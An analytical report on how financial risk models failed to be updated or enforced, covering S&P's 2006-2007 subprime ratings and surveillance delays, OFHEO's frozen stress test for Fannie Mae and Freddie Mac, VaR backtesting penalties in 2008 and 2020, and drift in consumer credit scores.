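In July 2006 S&P made a major change to LEVELS. Barnes confirmed that it raised the protection required for subprime ratings by 50% on average, compared with deals from 2005 and the first half of 2006. Senator Carl Levin, the subcommittee's chairman, put the increase at 40% for BBB subprime classes.

Suppose a BBB class needed a 5% cushion before the change and a 7% cushion after it. A deal S&P rated in June with a 5% cushion kept its BBB, while an identical deal rated in August would have needed 7%. Arturo Cifuentes, who had rated bonds at S&P's rival Moody's, told the senators that this creates two kinds of security with the same rating.

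S&P did not re-run its existing ratings through the new model. Barnes and Peter D'Erchia, the head of surveillance for all of structured finance, confirmed Raiter's account of this under oath while still working for S&P.

The omission weakened monitoring because a rating can be re-run with almost no wait for loan outcomes. An updated model reflects what the firm has learned from older loans, so it can flag a weak rating before anyone in the new pool has missed a payment. Surveillance relied on how the loans had performed, and D'Erchia said that in the past S&P had looked for at least 12 months of such data.

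The witnesses disagreed about the reason. Raiter said senior managers feared that re-rating would make ratings more volatile and reduce revenue. In October 2005 a member of D'Erchia's staff named a shortage of people as one of two main reasons. D'Erchia denied that resources were the problem. He said he did not need a forecast when he could see actual delinquencies every month, and that up-to-date credit scores and loan-to-value ratios were hard to get for existing deals.

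His argument works fairly well for a three-year-old deal but badly for one rated in June 2006, which had almost no payment history by July. S&P could presumably have run the new model on the original loan file, which needed no updating. According to Levin, S&P later adopted a policy of re-testing ratings within a year of a model change.

### From the first warning to the public notice

When S&P thinks it may lower a bond's rating, it can place the bond on CreditWatch, a public notice to investors. The table gives the agreed sequence for subprime mortgage bonds, though several dates are approximate.

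| Date | What happened | Days before the mass notice |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2006 | The head of mortgage surveillance reported that in over half of the 2006 subprime deals, severely delinquent loans equalled at least 25% of the protection of the lowest rated class | 238 |
| 11 January 2007 | Her group discussed a deflating housing bubble and recorded that ratings of A and below were in trouble in 80% of deals | 180 |
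| 7 February | Surveillance staff recommended public watch notices for lower classes in about 30 deals, and a private watch list for about 20 more | 153 |
| 12 February | A committee that included staff from the new-ratings group approved notices for 18 classes in 11 deals | 148 |
| 11 June | Surveillance reported on a re-run of all 18,000 subprime ratings since 1996. For classes rated BBB and lower, severe delinquencies now exceeded the available protection on average | 29 |
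| 29 June | S&P decided to speed up the revision of its surveillance criteria, expecting mass downgrades | 11 |
| 10 July | S&P put 612 classes on CreditWatch and tightened its criteria | 0 |

The November figure was an early warning but fell well short of proof. If the lowest rated class in a $500 million pool had $10 million of protection, the 25% mark would mean $2.5 million of severely delinquent loans. If all those borrowers defaulted and selling the homes recovered half the money, the loss would be $1.25 million, an eighth of the protection. But these deals were less than a year old, with years of possible defaults ahead. By June, on the same assumptions, loans already in serious trouble would on average use up more than half of the protection.

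The delay lasted 238 days. Surveillance took 85 days to go from its first report to a formal recommendation for public action. S&P then took 142 days to decide to act on a large scale and another 11 to announce it. So 153 days, or about 64% of the delay, came after Surveillance made its recommendation.

Even if S&P had followed all of the staff's advice, it would not have warned investors about most of the bad deals. Staff had asked for public notices on about 30 deals, and S&P's list for review on 1 July had 428. Their request was also small compared with the 80% of deals the group had remarked on in January. Perhaps the evidence on each deal was still limited, or perhaps staff asked for what they thought they could get. The agenda for the February meeting provided for rating actions only after the effect on the structured finance business had been "discussed and understood".

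S&P acknowledged in the U.S. Department of Justice statement that the February recommendations were not followed. The evidence about motive is weaker because it consists of what employees said. Several colleagues reported that the head of mortgage surveillance regularly complained that executives were stopping her from downgrading bonds because they feared losing business. Yet straight after the February decision, she wrote that she was "fine with where we are". The claim that the head of structured finance had ordered only "incremental downgrades" is third-hand, from a manager recalling what another manager had told him. Still, the committee that cut the list included people whose group earned its fees from new deals, which is an obvious argument for keeping monitoring staff independent.

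### Ratings that depended on other ratings

S&P used a separate model, CDO Evaluator, to rate collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a pool of bonds, often the lower classes of many mortgage deals, which a bank divides into new classes and sells. The agreed facts about the update to CDO Evaluator are more damaging than anything in the statement about LEVELS.

In 2004 the head of the CDO group set commercial goals for the update. He wanted it to have little effect on deals with low-rated assets, where S&P was doing good business, and to raise ratings by two or three notches on some stronger deals, where S&P wanted more market share. He resisted a senior analyst's proposed changes because he thought they would lose S&P business. He also had staff start testing his own table of default rates with customers, but S&P never adopted it.

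S&P planned to release the new version after 11 July 2005 and sent banks information about it beforehand. One investment bank replied that S&P would lose its advantage on pools of lower-rated assets. On 20 July a senior manager reported that S&P had "toned down and slowed down" the release. Levin interpreted internal emails as showing that the model then stayed on hold for more than a year while S&P looked for a way to justify not re-testing existing CDOs.

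From 7 February to 10 July 2007, S&P kept issuing and confirming ratings for CDOs backed largely by subprime bonds, without adjusting its criteria for the downgrades its own analysts expected. Eric Kolchinsky, who managed CDO ratings at Moody's, explained that the firm's analysts took a mortgage bond's current rating as given but marked it down a few notches if the bond was on watch. If S&P's rules were similar, every watch notice it held back also left some CDO looking safer than it was.

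### Failing to see and failing to act

S&P's defence is that the data were hard to read. D'Erchia testified that past delinquencies had not always led to losses, and that no significant losses had yet appeared in early 2007. Staff were debating whether more borrowers would default in total or whether the usual number were just defaulting sooner, which is hard to tell with young loans. He also testified that in February 2007 S&P began issuing watch notices without waiting for losses, a change in its practice. But the agreed facts show that many of the deals in the November report had already lost money, though perhaps not much. D'Erchia also acknowledged that he had disagreed with the head of structured finance about subprime downgrades.

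The surveillance group was short of people as well. In December 2006, nearly 1,000 deals had data more than a month out of date. In February 2007, D'Erchia offered the group's head some new recruits. She replied that they would not start until August and that she lacked the resources even for her existing work. D'Erchia told the senators that he had made up the shortage by moving staff from elsewhere.

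The agencies had made a broader argument to Congress in 2007, as *Rating agencies defend subprime role before Congress* reported. Michael Kanef of Moody's said that most subprime loans made from 2002 to 2005 had performed at least as well as earlier ones. Vicki Tillman of S&P said that some of the historical data behind its ratings had proved less useful than before. The default rates that Rajan and colleagues compiled support Kanef's claim for 2002 to 2004, when loans did better than those of 2001, but not for 2005. But rising house prices were keeping defaults down, so good performance was weak evidence that the models were still sound. The agencies' argument also does little to excuse what S&P did after November 2006.

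S&P mostly saw the problem in the lower classes and failed to act, but it seems to have missed the risk to the AAA classes. Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive of Moody's, said that by 2006 half the loans in a subprime pool would have had to default, with only half of each home's value recovered, before a bond his firm rated AAA lost any money. That is a loss of roughly 25%. On 27 June 2007 an S&P analyst warned that losses on the 2006 loans could exceed 25%, and the head of mortgage surveillance commented that defaults might then reach AA and AAA bonds. By February 2010, 93% of the 2006 subprime bonds originally rated AAA were rated as junk. If S&P had acted promptly on the November report, it would have warned buyers of the lower classes and of the CDOs built from them, but the report contained no sign that the AAA bonds were at risk.

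## The capital model for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2002 to 2008

From 2002 to 2008, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big government-sponsored mortgage companies, ran its capital model every quarter on all the mortgages on the firms' books, but it never re-estimated the equations that predicted default. S&P, by contrast, updated its mortgage model in 2006 but did not run its old ratings through the new version. Three Federal Reserve economists later rebuilt part of the regulator's model and found that defaults in the crisis were four to five times what the equations predicted (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, 2015).

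Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders rather than lending to home buyers themselves. They either keep the mortgages as investments or package them into securities and guarantee payment to investors, for a yearly fee of about 0.2% of the balance. In June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans. Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) in 1992 to make sure they had enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. They had to hold capital of at least 2.5% of the assets they owned plus 0.45% of the loans they guaranteed. A second requirement came from a stress test, a calculation of how much a firm would lose in very bad conditions.

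### How the test worked

OFHEO's *Risk-Based Capital* (2001), the final rule, describes a simulation of ten bad years. The credit side of it had four steps:

1. Equations gave the chance that each group of similar loans would default, pay off early or carry on. The probability of default was exp(b·X) / (1 + exp(b·X) + exp(c·X)), where X is the facts about the loans, b the default coefficients and c the coefficients for early repayment. The facts included the loan's age, its original loan-to-value ratio, the chance that the home was now worth less than the loan, and whether the owner was an investor. Credit scores were not among them. OFHEO estimated the coefficients on loans made from 1979 to 1997.
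2. OFHEO adjusted the equations to a benchmark, the worst regional losses it could find. Of the loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, 14.9% defaulted within ten years. Each default cost 63.3% of the balance, for a total loss of 9.4%.
3. House prices followed the path they had taken in that part of the country from 1984 to 1993. They rose by about 2% over the first ten quarters and then fell to 11% below their peak. OFHEO ran the test once with sharply rising interest rates and once with sharply falling ones, and used whichever result called for more capital.
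4. The model projected fees, losses and expenses month by month to find the point at which the firm's capital would be lowest. In OFHEO's example, a firm starts with $10 billion and has $1 billion left in the worst month, so it needs $9 billion to survive. The law added 30% for management and operations risk, which makes the requirement $11.7 billion.

The stress test never required more capital than the flat minimum did. Freddie Mac's requirement under the test stayed below 2% of assets from 2003 to 2007, while its minimum ranged from 3% to 4.5%. In a 2002 paper that Fannie Mae published, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors had estimated the risk of insolvency for a firm that met the standard at "effectively zero". The test still showed ample capital at both firms in early 2008. That September the government declared them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually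 put $187.5 billion into them.

### What re-estimation would have changed

Frame and colleagues studied 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the firms' business. They did not have the firms' own loan records, so they used a commercial dataset from the companies that collect mortgage payments, which identifies the loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac held or guaranteed. When they fitted OFHEO's equations to these data for 1994 to 2000, the coefficients were close to the published ones, so the dataset seems to have been a good substitute.

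They first put the actual later path of house prices and interest rates into the published equations, so that a bad economic forecast couldn't explain any errors. The equations predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default within two years, both at the end of 2007 and in 2008. The actual rates were about 2.0% and 2.5%. From 2002 to 2006 the errors were small but consistently in the same direction, which a routine backtest could have detected.

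The researchers then re-estimated the equations every quarter on the latest seven years of data, which roughly halved the errors after 2006. In the data from before 2000, a loan for more than 90% of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as one for less than 60%. By the end of 2008, the re-estimated ratio was 16. This is concept drift, and it was much less visible in the mix of loans, because lending standards at the two firms slipped only modestly. A tenth of new borrowers had credit scores below 650 in 1999, and by 2007 that cutoff had fallen to 625.

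A third version added credit scores, loan documentation and county unemployment, and replaced regional house prices with county ones. Unemployment and county prices accounted for most of the change in the forecasts, while credit scores and documentation had no significant effect. This version predicted the rise in defaults in 2006 and 2007 but overpredicted them from 2008 to 2010.

To see how this would have affected capital, Frame and colleagues ran each version through the ten-year test. In the table, an alarm starts in the first quarter when estimated losses, net of fees, exceeded the 0.45% capital requirement that already applied to the firms' guarantees.

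| Equations | Alarm with OFHEO's house prices | Alarm with the actual fall in prices | Estimated loss in the third quarter of 2008, with OFHEO's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Around the start of 2007 | 1.70% |
| Re-estimated, with more variables | Near the end of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 | 3.70% |

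The original test would have given a warning in the quarter when the firms failed. Frame and colleagues conclude that the updated and extended model would have given one about a year earlier, though their quarterly figures suggest closer to three quarters. When the model also uses the actual fall in house prices, they date the warning to the end of 2006, but their detailed results already show a loss of 0.67% in the third quarter of that year.

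In an earlier set of slides, *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2013) named stale data as "by far the most important" cause of the failure. Re-estimating the equations more than tripled the estimated losses, which fits that explanation. The timing fits it less well, because re-estimation alone would have brought the alarm forward by three quarters, and so would using the actual fall in prices alone.

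The re-estimated versions may also have had an unfair advantage. Frame and colleagues counted a loan as a default once foreclosure was complete, but dated the default to the last payment. OFHEO's timetable allowed four months of missed payments and 13 months for foreclosure. Unless the researchers left out foreclosures still pending at each re-estimation, their equations used outcomes that OFHEO would not have had for another year or more.

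An alarm also would not have shown how large the losses would become. A loss of 0.67% in 2006 implied a need for about 50% more capital against these loans, but did not point to insolvency. As a rough estimate for late 2008, the original equations imply losses of about $20 billion on $3.9 trillion (three quarters of $5.2 trillion), the re-estimated equations $66 billion, and the extended equations $144 billion. The firms had started 2008 with about $71 billion of capital, and they lost $181 billion on home-loan guarantees from 2008 to 2010.

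### Whether the scenario was too mild

National house prices fell by almost 18%, compared with 11% in OFHEO's scenario. Frame and colleagues caution that this doesn't by itself show that the test was flawed. A regulator could choose a scenario so extreme that the firms would never fail, but holding that much capital might cost more than it was worth. The firms failed despite the test because the crisis was harsher than the scenario, which can happen with any test short of the most extreme one.

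Few others expected such a fall. The 2013 slides reproduce an August 2005 forecast in which analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers gave a 5% chance to a "meltdown", in which prices would fall 5% a year for three years. Prices fell about 10% a year from the end of 2005 to the end of 2008, by the measure in the slides. The alarm in 2006 therefore depends on a scenario that a regulator would have had trouble defending at the time.

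Frame and colleagues criticize OFHEO for letting house prices rise for the first two and a half years of the test, when they think new loans are most likely to default. The criticism seems fair, but the effect may have been smaller than they suggest. OFHEO put the peak in defaults between a loan's fourth and seventh years. If that is right, a new loan would have reached its riskiest age after prices in the test had started falling. The early rise in prices would have mattered more for loans that were already two or three years old.

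### The loans that were not there yet

The problem with the scenario would have mattered less if the test had covered more of the loans that later defaulted. The test included only the mortgages on a firm's books that day and those it had already contracted to buy, and it assumed no other new business for ten years. But more than half of the firms' loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007.

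Suppose a firm guarantees $1 trillion of older loans that would lose 0.2% under stress. The test gives a loss of $2 billion, below the flat minimum of $4.5 billion. Over the next two years the firm adds $500 billion of loans that would lose 3%. If nobody repays early, the stress loss rises to $17 billion, while the minimum rises to only $6.75 billion. A quarterly test would include the new loans only after the firm had guaranteed them.

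This explains why even the reconstruction's improved versions, taken literally, imply that the firms could have survived the same housing bust two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. It also explains why estimated losses rose sharply so late. By then, OFHEO would have had to make the firms raise capital, charge more or shrink while the housing market was falling, which could have made the crisis worse.

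The 1992 law required the stress test to assume that the firms would take on no new business, but it allowed OFHEO to add new business four years after issuing the rule, which meant from September 2005. GAO, Congress's auditor, advised against doing so in *OFHEO's Risk-Based Capital Stress Test* (2002). OFHEO would have had to specify what loans the firms would buy over ten years, how they would fund them and how managers would respond to the simulated crisis, which GAO considered inherently speculative.

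Their objection to ten years was reasonable, but a shorter extension looks feasible. For loans the firms had contracted to buy, the test already assumed the same mix of loans as in the previous six months. OFHEO could have assumed another year or two of purchases with that mix. This would have given more weight to the newest loans, though it wouldn't have predicted any further decline in quality.

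Even without new business, separating the results by vintage would have helped. These are Frame and colleagues' estimates for each vintage in the second quarter of its own year, all using OFHEO's house prices. A negative loss means fees would have more than covered the defaults.

| Vintage | Estimated loss, original equations | Estimated loss, re-estimated with more variables |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | −0.09% | −0.30% |
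| 2005 | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| 2006 | 0.26% | 0.44% |
| 2007 | 0.38% | 1.01% |

The frozen equations greatly underestimated losses, but they still ranked each new vintage as worse than the last. By the third quarter of 2007, they put the loss on that year's loans at 0.60%, a year before the estimate for the whole book passed 0.45%. One vintage above 0.45% would not have broken any rule, because the requirement applied to the whole book. But it was a warning that required neither new coefficients nor knowledge of future house prices, and the whole-book estimate obscured it by including older loans with lower estimated losses.

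### Why the model stayed frozen

The 1992 law, as set out in the US Code's *Risk-based capital levels*, required OFHEO to put the test's methods, variables and parameters in a regulation after public comment. The regulation had to be specific enough for someone else to run the test in the same way, so OFHEO published every equation and coefficient. Its acting director told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box". Changing any equation or coefficient meant going through the regulatory process again.

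In the 2001 rule, OFHEO expected to re-estimate the model from time to time as new data came in. Some commenters wanted a set process for routine updates, while others, including Fannie Mae, wanted changes severely limited. OFHEO declined to commit to either approach.

The procedure was slow, but OFHEO could still change the rule. OFHEO (2002) amended it within 14 months of issuing it. OFHEO's *Risk-Based Capital Regulation Amendment* (2006) proposed technical changes in June 2006, and OFHEO issued a set of technical amendments that December. At that pace, it could probably have updated the default coefficients every year or two.

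Frame and colleagues think politics explains much of the rest. OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year, and the two firms spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. While OFHEO was investigating Fannie Mae's accounts, its initial 2005 budget made its funding conditional on replacing its director. Staff had good reason to avoid changes that would raise the firms' capital requirements. But this explanation is inferred from their incentives, and in 2013 the same researchers still called the reason an open question.

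Publication let the firms plan ahead, and the researchers could rebuild the test years later only because OFHEO had printed the coefficients. But besides causing delay, publication also let the firms see which risks the test missed and take more of them. Commenters on OFHEO's 1999 proposal had already warned that a firm could buy cheap contracts that paid off only in the test's two interest-rate scenarios.

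Still, OFHEO could have published new coefficients as openly as the old ones, so most of the loss of accuracy came from keeping the model stable. OFHEO released the test's computer code with a made-up set of loans but kept the firms' actual loan data confidential. Outsiders could confirm that the test followed its rules, but they needed loan outcomes from another source to find out that its predictions were wrong.

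## Backtesting of trading-risk models in 2008 and 2020

No rule obliged OFHEO to act when defaults exceeded its model's predictions. By contrast, banks that used their own models to set capital for trading risk had to count the days on which they lost more than the model had estimated, and their capital requirement rose with the count. The first formal counts were due by the end of 1998. A trading desk knows within a day whether its estimate held, so outcome delay was hardly a problem. Even so, the penalty proved too small for the failures of 2007 and 2008, and regulators softened it in 2020.

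### Value at risk and the traffic-light test

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a bank's positions should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. If a bank's one-day VaR at 99% confidence is $10 million, it should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. VaR does not measure how far losses could exceed that amount. Banks often calculate it by applying each past day's market moves to today's positions and ranking the results. With five years of history, or about 1,250 days, the 99% VaR is roughly the thirteenth-worst result.

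The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out the backtest. Every quarter, a bank looks back over about 250 trading days and counts its exceptions, the days when it lost more than its VaR.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 | Usually nothing |
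| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 3.40 to 3.85 | Raises the multiplier unless the bank can show that its model is sound |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | Raises the multiplier automatically |

The bank's capital requirement is its average ten-day VaR times the multiplier. If that average is $100 million, the bank needs $300 million in the green zone, $340 million after five exceptions and $400 million after ten.

The count also depends on how the bank measures its daily result. Fairly steady fee income can hide a trading loss, and trades made during the day can add losses the model was not meant to cover. The Basle Committee therefore urged banks to run the test both on actual results and on the results they would have had if their positions had not changed since the previous day.

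### Deriving the zones

An accurate 99% model has a 1% chance of an exception each day. If the days are independent, the number of exceptions X in 250 days follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The chances of zero, one, two, three and four exceptions are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%, which add up to 89.2%. An accurate model therefore has five or more exceptions in 10.8% of years, and ten or more in about one year in 4,000.

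The same formula gives the results for models that cover less than 99% of days. The table combines the Basle Committee's published probabilities with a calculation of how much too low the VaR would be if daily results were normally distributed.

| True coverage | VaR too low by | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 0% | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 12% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
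| 97% | 19% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 25% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 29% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with 98% coverage has, on average, twice as many exceptions as it should, but it still lands in the green zone in 44% of years. Starting the yellow zone at four exceptions would cut that to 26%, but would also flag an accurate model in 24% of years. The Committee used three zones because no single threshold works well for both detecting inaccurate models and avoiding false alarms.

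More data would improve the test, but collecting it takes years. With 1,000 days of data and an alarm at 16 exceptions, the false-alarm rate is about 5% and the test catches a model with 98% coverage about 85% of the time. Those 1,000 days take four years, by which time the bank will probably have changed its positions and its model. Trading desks get outcomes almost at once, but they still have to wait for evidence because exceptions are rare. Larger failures show up sooner. If volatility doubles and the model doesn't adjust, exceptions occur on about 12% of days, and the bank can expect to reach ten after about four months. A sequential test, which weighs the evidence after every result, could shorten the wait further.

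The Committee meant the higher multiplier to bring capital back to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days imply 98% coverage. Under a normal distribution, the 99% loss is about 1.13 times the 98% loss, so a multiplier of 3 needs to rise by about 0.40. The same calculation for ten exceptions gives an increase of 0.99, compared with the Committee's 1.00. The Committee said that fat tails (more extreme losses than a normal distribution predicts) were an important factor in choosing the increases. Their effect is hard to see, since every increase from five to ten exceptions is within about 0.03 of the normal calculation.

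### What a simple count leaves out

Suppose two banks each have a VaR of $10 million. One has four losses of $11 million spread over the year, and the other has four losses of $60 million in a single week. Both are in the green zone, and neither needs more capital. But if the model were accurate and days were independent, the chance of four exceptions in any given week would be about one in 20 million. The second bank's model has stopped working, and the bank has lost $240 million on those four days, compared with the first bank's $44 million.

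The Basle Committee recognized that losses far above VaR were more worrying than losses just above it, but left supervisors to use their judgement to account for this. It also said the test's main assumption was that each day's outcome is independent of the others. That assumption is weakest in a crisis, when one turbulent day tends to follow another.

The count also catches only too many exceptions, so a bank with none for years stays in the green zone, although this too can be a sign of bad calibration.

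### Exceptions in 2007 and 2008

*VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, a late-2007 article in the trade magazine *Risk*, compiled the exceptions that large banks disclosed for the third quarter of that year, when the subprime crisis reached trading desks. The last column shows the average number of exceptions an accurate model would produce in a quarter of 63 trading days.

| Bank | Confidence level | Earlier in 2007 | Third quarter of 2007 | Expected in a quarter |
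|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 99% | 0 | 16 | 0.6 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 2 | 7 | 0.6 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 1 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 1 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 0 | 3 | 3.2 |

UBS went from green to red within the quarter. Credit Suisse had nine exceptions in nine months, one short of red, and announced that it would revise its models to allow for assets falling together. Lehman had three exceptions, as many as an accurate model would produce in a quarter and well below the nine or so expected over the year to date. It went bankrupt a year later. A VaR backtest covers only daily trading losses, which are not the only way a bank can fail, so Lehman's good result was little evidence that it was safe.

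UBS reported 29 exceptions for all of 2007 and 50 for 2008. It explained in its 2008 annual report that its model used five years of data and so did not respond quickly to higher volatility. That is plausible, since a month of turmoil is only about 21 of the 1,250 days in such a window. The long window may also help explain why the bank had no exceptions from 1999 to 2006, because data from the turbulent late 1990s would have kept VaR too high in the calmer years that followed. Fee income in the daily results could have had a similar effect. Whatever the cause, an accurate model has only a 0.7% chance of going two years without an exception, and about two chances in a billion of going eight. A two-sided test could have detected the shortage of exceptions by the end of 2000.

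Volatility was only part of the problem. UBS did not know the extent of its subprime exposure until August 2007, according to the *UBS Subprime Report* (2008) by the SFBC, the Swiss banking regulator. A bank can't properly calculate the risk of positions it doesn't know it has, and the Basle Committee had classed failures to capture positions among the most serious causes of exceptions. *UBS report lists failures in risk management* describes the bank's own findings that its investment bank had depended on VaR, which proved "inappropriate", and that teams trading subprime assets had asked for higher risk limits while UBS's own analysts were warning about that market.

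The backtest could not have warned UBS before its first big trading losses, because an exception is recorded only after a loss. But UBS was in the red zone by the end of September 2007, before the 50 exceptions of 2008. At that point, Basel's rules called for an investigation and immediate work on the model. UBS's explanation for 2008 suggests that the bank kept using the five-year window.

The penalty was also too small by then. Fifty exceptions in 250 days mean 80% coverage. By the Committee's method, again assuming normal results, restoring the 99% standard would have required a multiplier of about 8.3, but the Basel scale stopped at 4, the multiplier for ten or more exceptions. Credit Suisse's *Basel II Pillar 3* (2009), a disclosure for the first half of that year, notes that the Swiss regulator imposed higher multipliers than Basel's for more than ten exceptions.

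Models elsewhere caught up, but late. Campbell's survey of large banks, *The risk of value-at-risk*, found that exceptions soared in 2008 and that VaR rose sharply at most of the banks, most steeply in the last quarter.

### How regulators softened the penalty in 2020

Markets became extremely volatile again in March 2020. On 30 March the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, reported more exceptions "across the industry" in its *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020). The PRA let banks offset the higher multiplier by holding less capital against risks that their VaR models left out. The largest possible rise in the multiplier, from 3 to 4, adds a third to VaR-based capital, matching the maximum relief reported in *PRA relief to save banks up to 33% on VAR-based charges*.

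The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, followed on 16 April. It cut a separate multiplier, which its supervisors set by judgement, to offset the rise in the multiplier based on exceptions (ECB, 2020). It wanted banks to keep trading in financial markets, and promised to review the decision after six months.

EU legislators then changed the rule itself. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2020/873* (2020) let supervisors exclude exceptions in 2020 and 2021 from the penalty calculation, case by case, if those exceptions did not result from deficiencies in the model. Its preamble says that Basel's rules already allowed supervisors to smooth out extraordinary events but that EU law did not fully allow this. The PRA's *Update to the temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020) then ended the British offset on 30 September and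 told banks to apply for exclusions under the new rule instead.

The shared reason was that the penalty is procyclical, meaning that it raises capital requirements just when losses make capital scarce. If volatility doubles a bank's average VaR from $100 million to $200 million and pushes its model into the red zone, its requirement rises from $300 million to $800 million, and $200 million of that increase comes from the higher multiplier. A bank that can't raise the money has to cut its trading, which can make markets even more volatile.

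There is also a good statistical argument for relief. The multiplier corrects for a VaR that is too low. Once the model has incorporated the new volatility, its VaR may no longer be too low, but the old exceptions stay in the count for up to a year. The higher VaR and the higher multiplier then both raise the bank's capital requirement for the same error.

The objection to regulators suspending a trigger in a crisis is that banks have less reason to build models that adjust quickly if they expect relief. A slow model will usually pass backtests in calm years, so the penalty matters mainly in turbulent ones. The ECB's relief was also awkward because it reduced a multiplier that, by the ECB's own description, compensates for banks underestimating their capital needs, at a time when backtests suggested that many models were underestimating risk.

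The Basle Committee had anticipated the dilemma in 1996. It accepted that a "major regime shift" could produce many exceptions for a single reason, and suggested that a supervisor might then have the bank update its model as quickly as it could. But it wanted this exemption only in "the most extraordinary circumstances" and otherwise committed itself to an automatic increase. The pandemic was a reasonable candidate for the exemption, but the EU's 2020 rule did not make relief conditional on updating the model.

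UBS could have said in 2008 that markets had changed and its model was working as designed, but the five-year window was part of that design and could itself count as a deficiency. A rise in exceptions at every bank does not prove that the models were sound either, since the banks may share the same weakness. Comparing the number of exceptions across banks would help. In the third quarter of 2007, UBS had more than twice as many as Credit Suisse at the same confidence level, which suggests that the common shock was not the only cause, though the banks' positions also differed. A supervisor could excuse the number typical for that quarter and still penalize the excess.

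The 2020 measures at least let the count of backtesting exceptions continue and softened only the resulting increase in capital requirements. Separating the count from the response is useful for any automatic trigger, including one for an AI agent, because an operator can relax the response without losing the evidence.

### The rule now in force

The current international standard, published by the BIS (the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee), keeps the same three zones. The multiplier is now 1.50 in the green zone, 1.70 to 1.92 in the middle zone (now called amber), and 2.00 in the red zone, so the maximum penalty is still a third. It applies to expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, which reflects the size of those losses as VaR did not, but the backtest still counts exceptions to VaR.

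Canada and Japan have adopted the new market-risk standards. The EU has postponed them twice, to 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 its banks still use the older multiplier of 3 to 4. Britain expects to apply the part for internal models from 2028, and American regulators issued a new proposal in March 2026 without a clear starting date.

The EU has also written the crisis exemption into its new rules in advance. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/789* (2025), the exemption applies only if the European Banking Authority finds serious cross-border market stress or a major regime shift, and finds that this probably makes the backtest a poor guide to whether models are adequate. It has to consider how suddenly the shock came, whether correlations changed, and how volatility compares with 2008 and 2020. A jump in volatility alone may not be enough. These criteria make it harder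 for regulators to improvise relief, but banks can also use them to anticipate it.

Regulators have softened another automatic penalty, this time without a crisis. The new standards include a profit-and-loss attribution test, which checks how well a trading desk's risk model explains its daily results. A desk that fails must use a standard formula to calculate its capital. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), adopted in June, would make the test a monitoring tool with no direct effect on capital until the end of 2029. The Commission argued that desks were failing without necessarily having deficient models, and that other jurisdictions had already made the test non-binding.

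## Consumer credit scores in 2008 and 2020

In 2020 European regulators relaxed the penalty for failed backtests but still counted the failures. The CARES Act, the American relief law of March 2020, instead changed the data by requiring lenders to report as up to date many borrowers who had stopped paying. Average credit scores then rose even though unemployment was the worst since the 1930s. In 2008 lenders had reported missed payments as usual, but people with a given score became much more likely to default.

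A consumer credit score condenses a person's credit file into one number. The most widely used American scores come from FICO and run from 300 to 850. The main inputs are the person's payment history, what they owe, and their card utilization, which is the share of their credit card limits they are using. A score therefore depends on what lenders report to credit bureaus. Federal Reserve researchers usually count scores below 620 as subprime.

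### More defaults at the same score

In 2005 and 2006, borrowers with FICO scores of about 650 to 670 had a default rate of 2%. By 2007 and 2008, borrowers with scores of about 710 to 720 had the same rate. The figures are from FICO's chief research officer, Jennings, in *Credit Scores Aren't Broken, But Are Being Enhanced With New Analytics*. If 20 points double the odds, a shift of 50 to 60 points multiplies the odds of default at a given score by roughly six to eight.

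FICO's rival VantageScore found a similar change in new home loans in *Credit Score Stability in a Changing Risk Environment* (2009). At a score of 750, on a scale that then ran from 501 to 990, the share of borrowers who fell 90 days behind rose from 0.4% between June 2003 and June 2005 to 2.4% between June 2006 and June 2008, before the worst of the crisis. These figures probably describe everyone who scored 750 or more, because they come from a chart of cumulative rates.

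Each lower score band still had a higher default rate than the one above it, though the differences had narrowed slightly. The shift also varied widely by product. Defaults on new credit cards rose by only about 25%, so a lender that raised all its cut-offs based on the mortgage figures would have refused many card applicants whose risk had changed much less.

Both companies sell scores and have an interest in showing that the ranking held. FICO's best evidence is a test of a later version, Score 9, which it built on data from the calm years 2011 to 2013. On mortgages from 2006 to 2008, Score 9 ranked borrowers almost as well as Score 8, which FICO had built on data from that period. With either version, the 30% of accounts it ranked riskiest contained about 62% of those that went bad.

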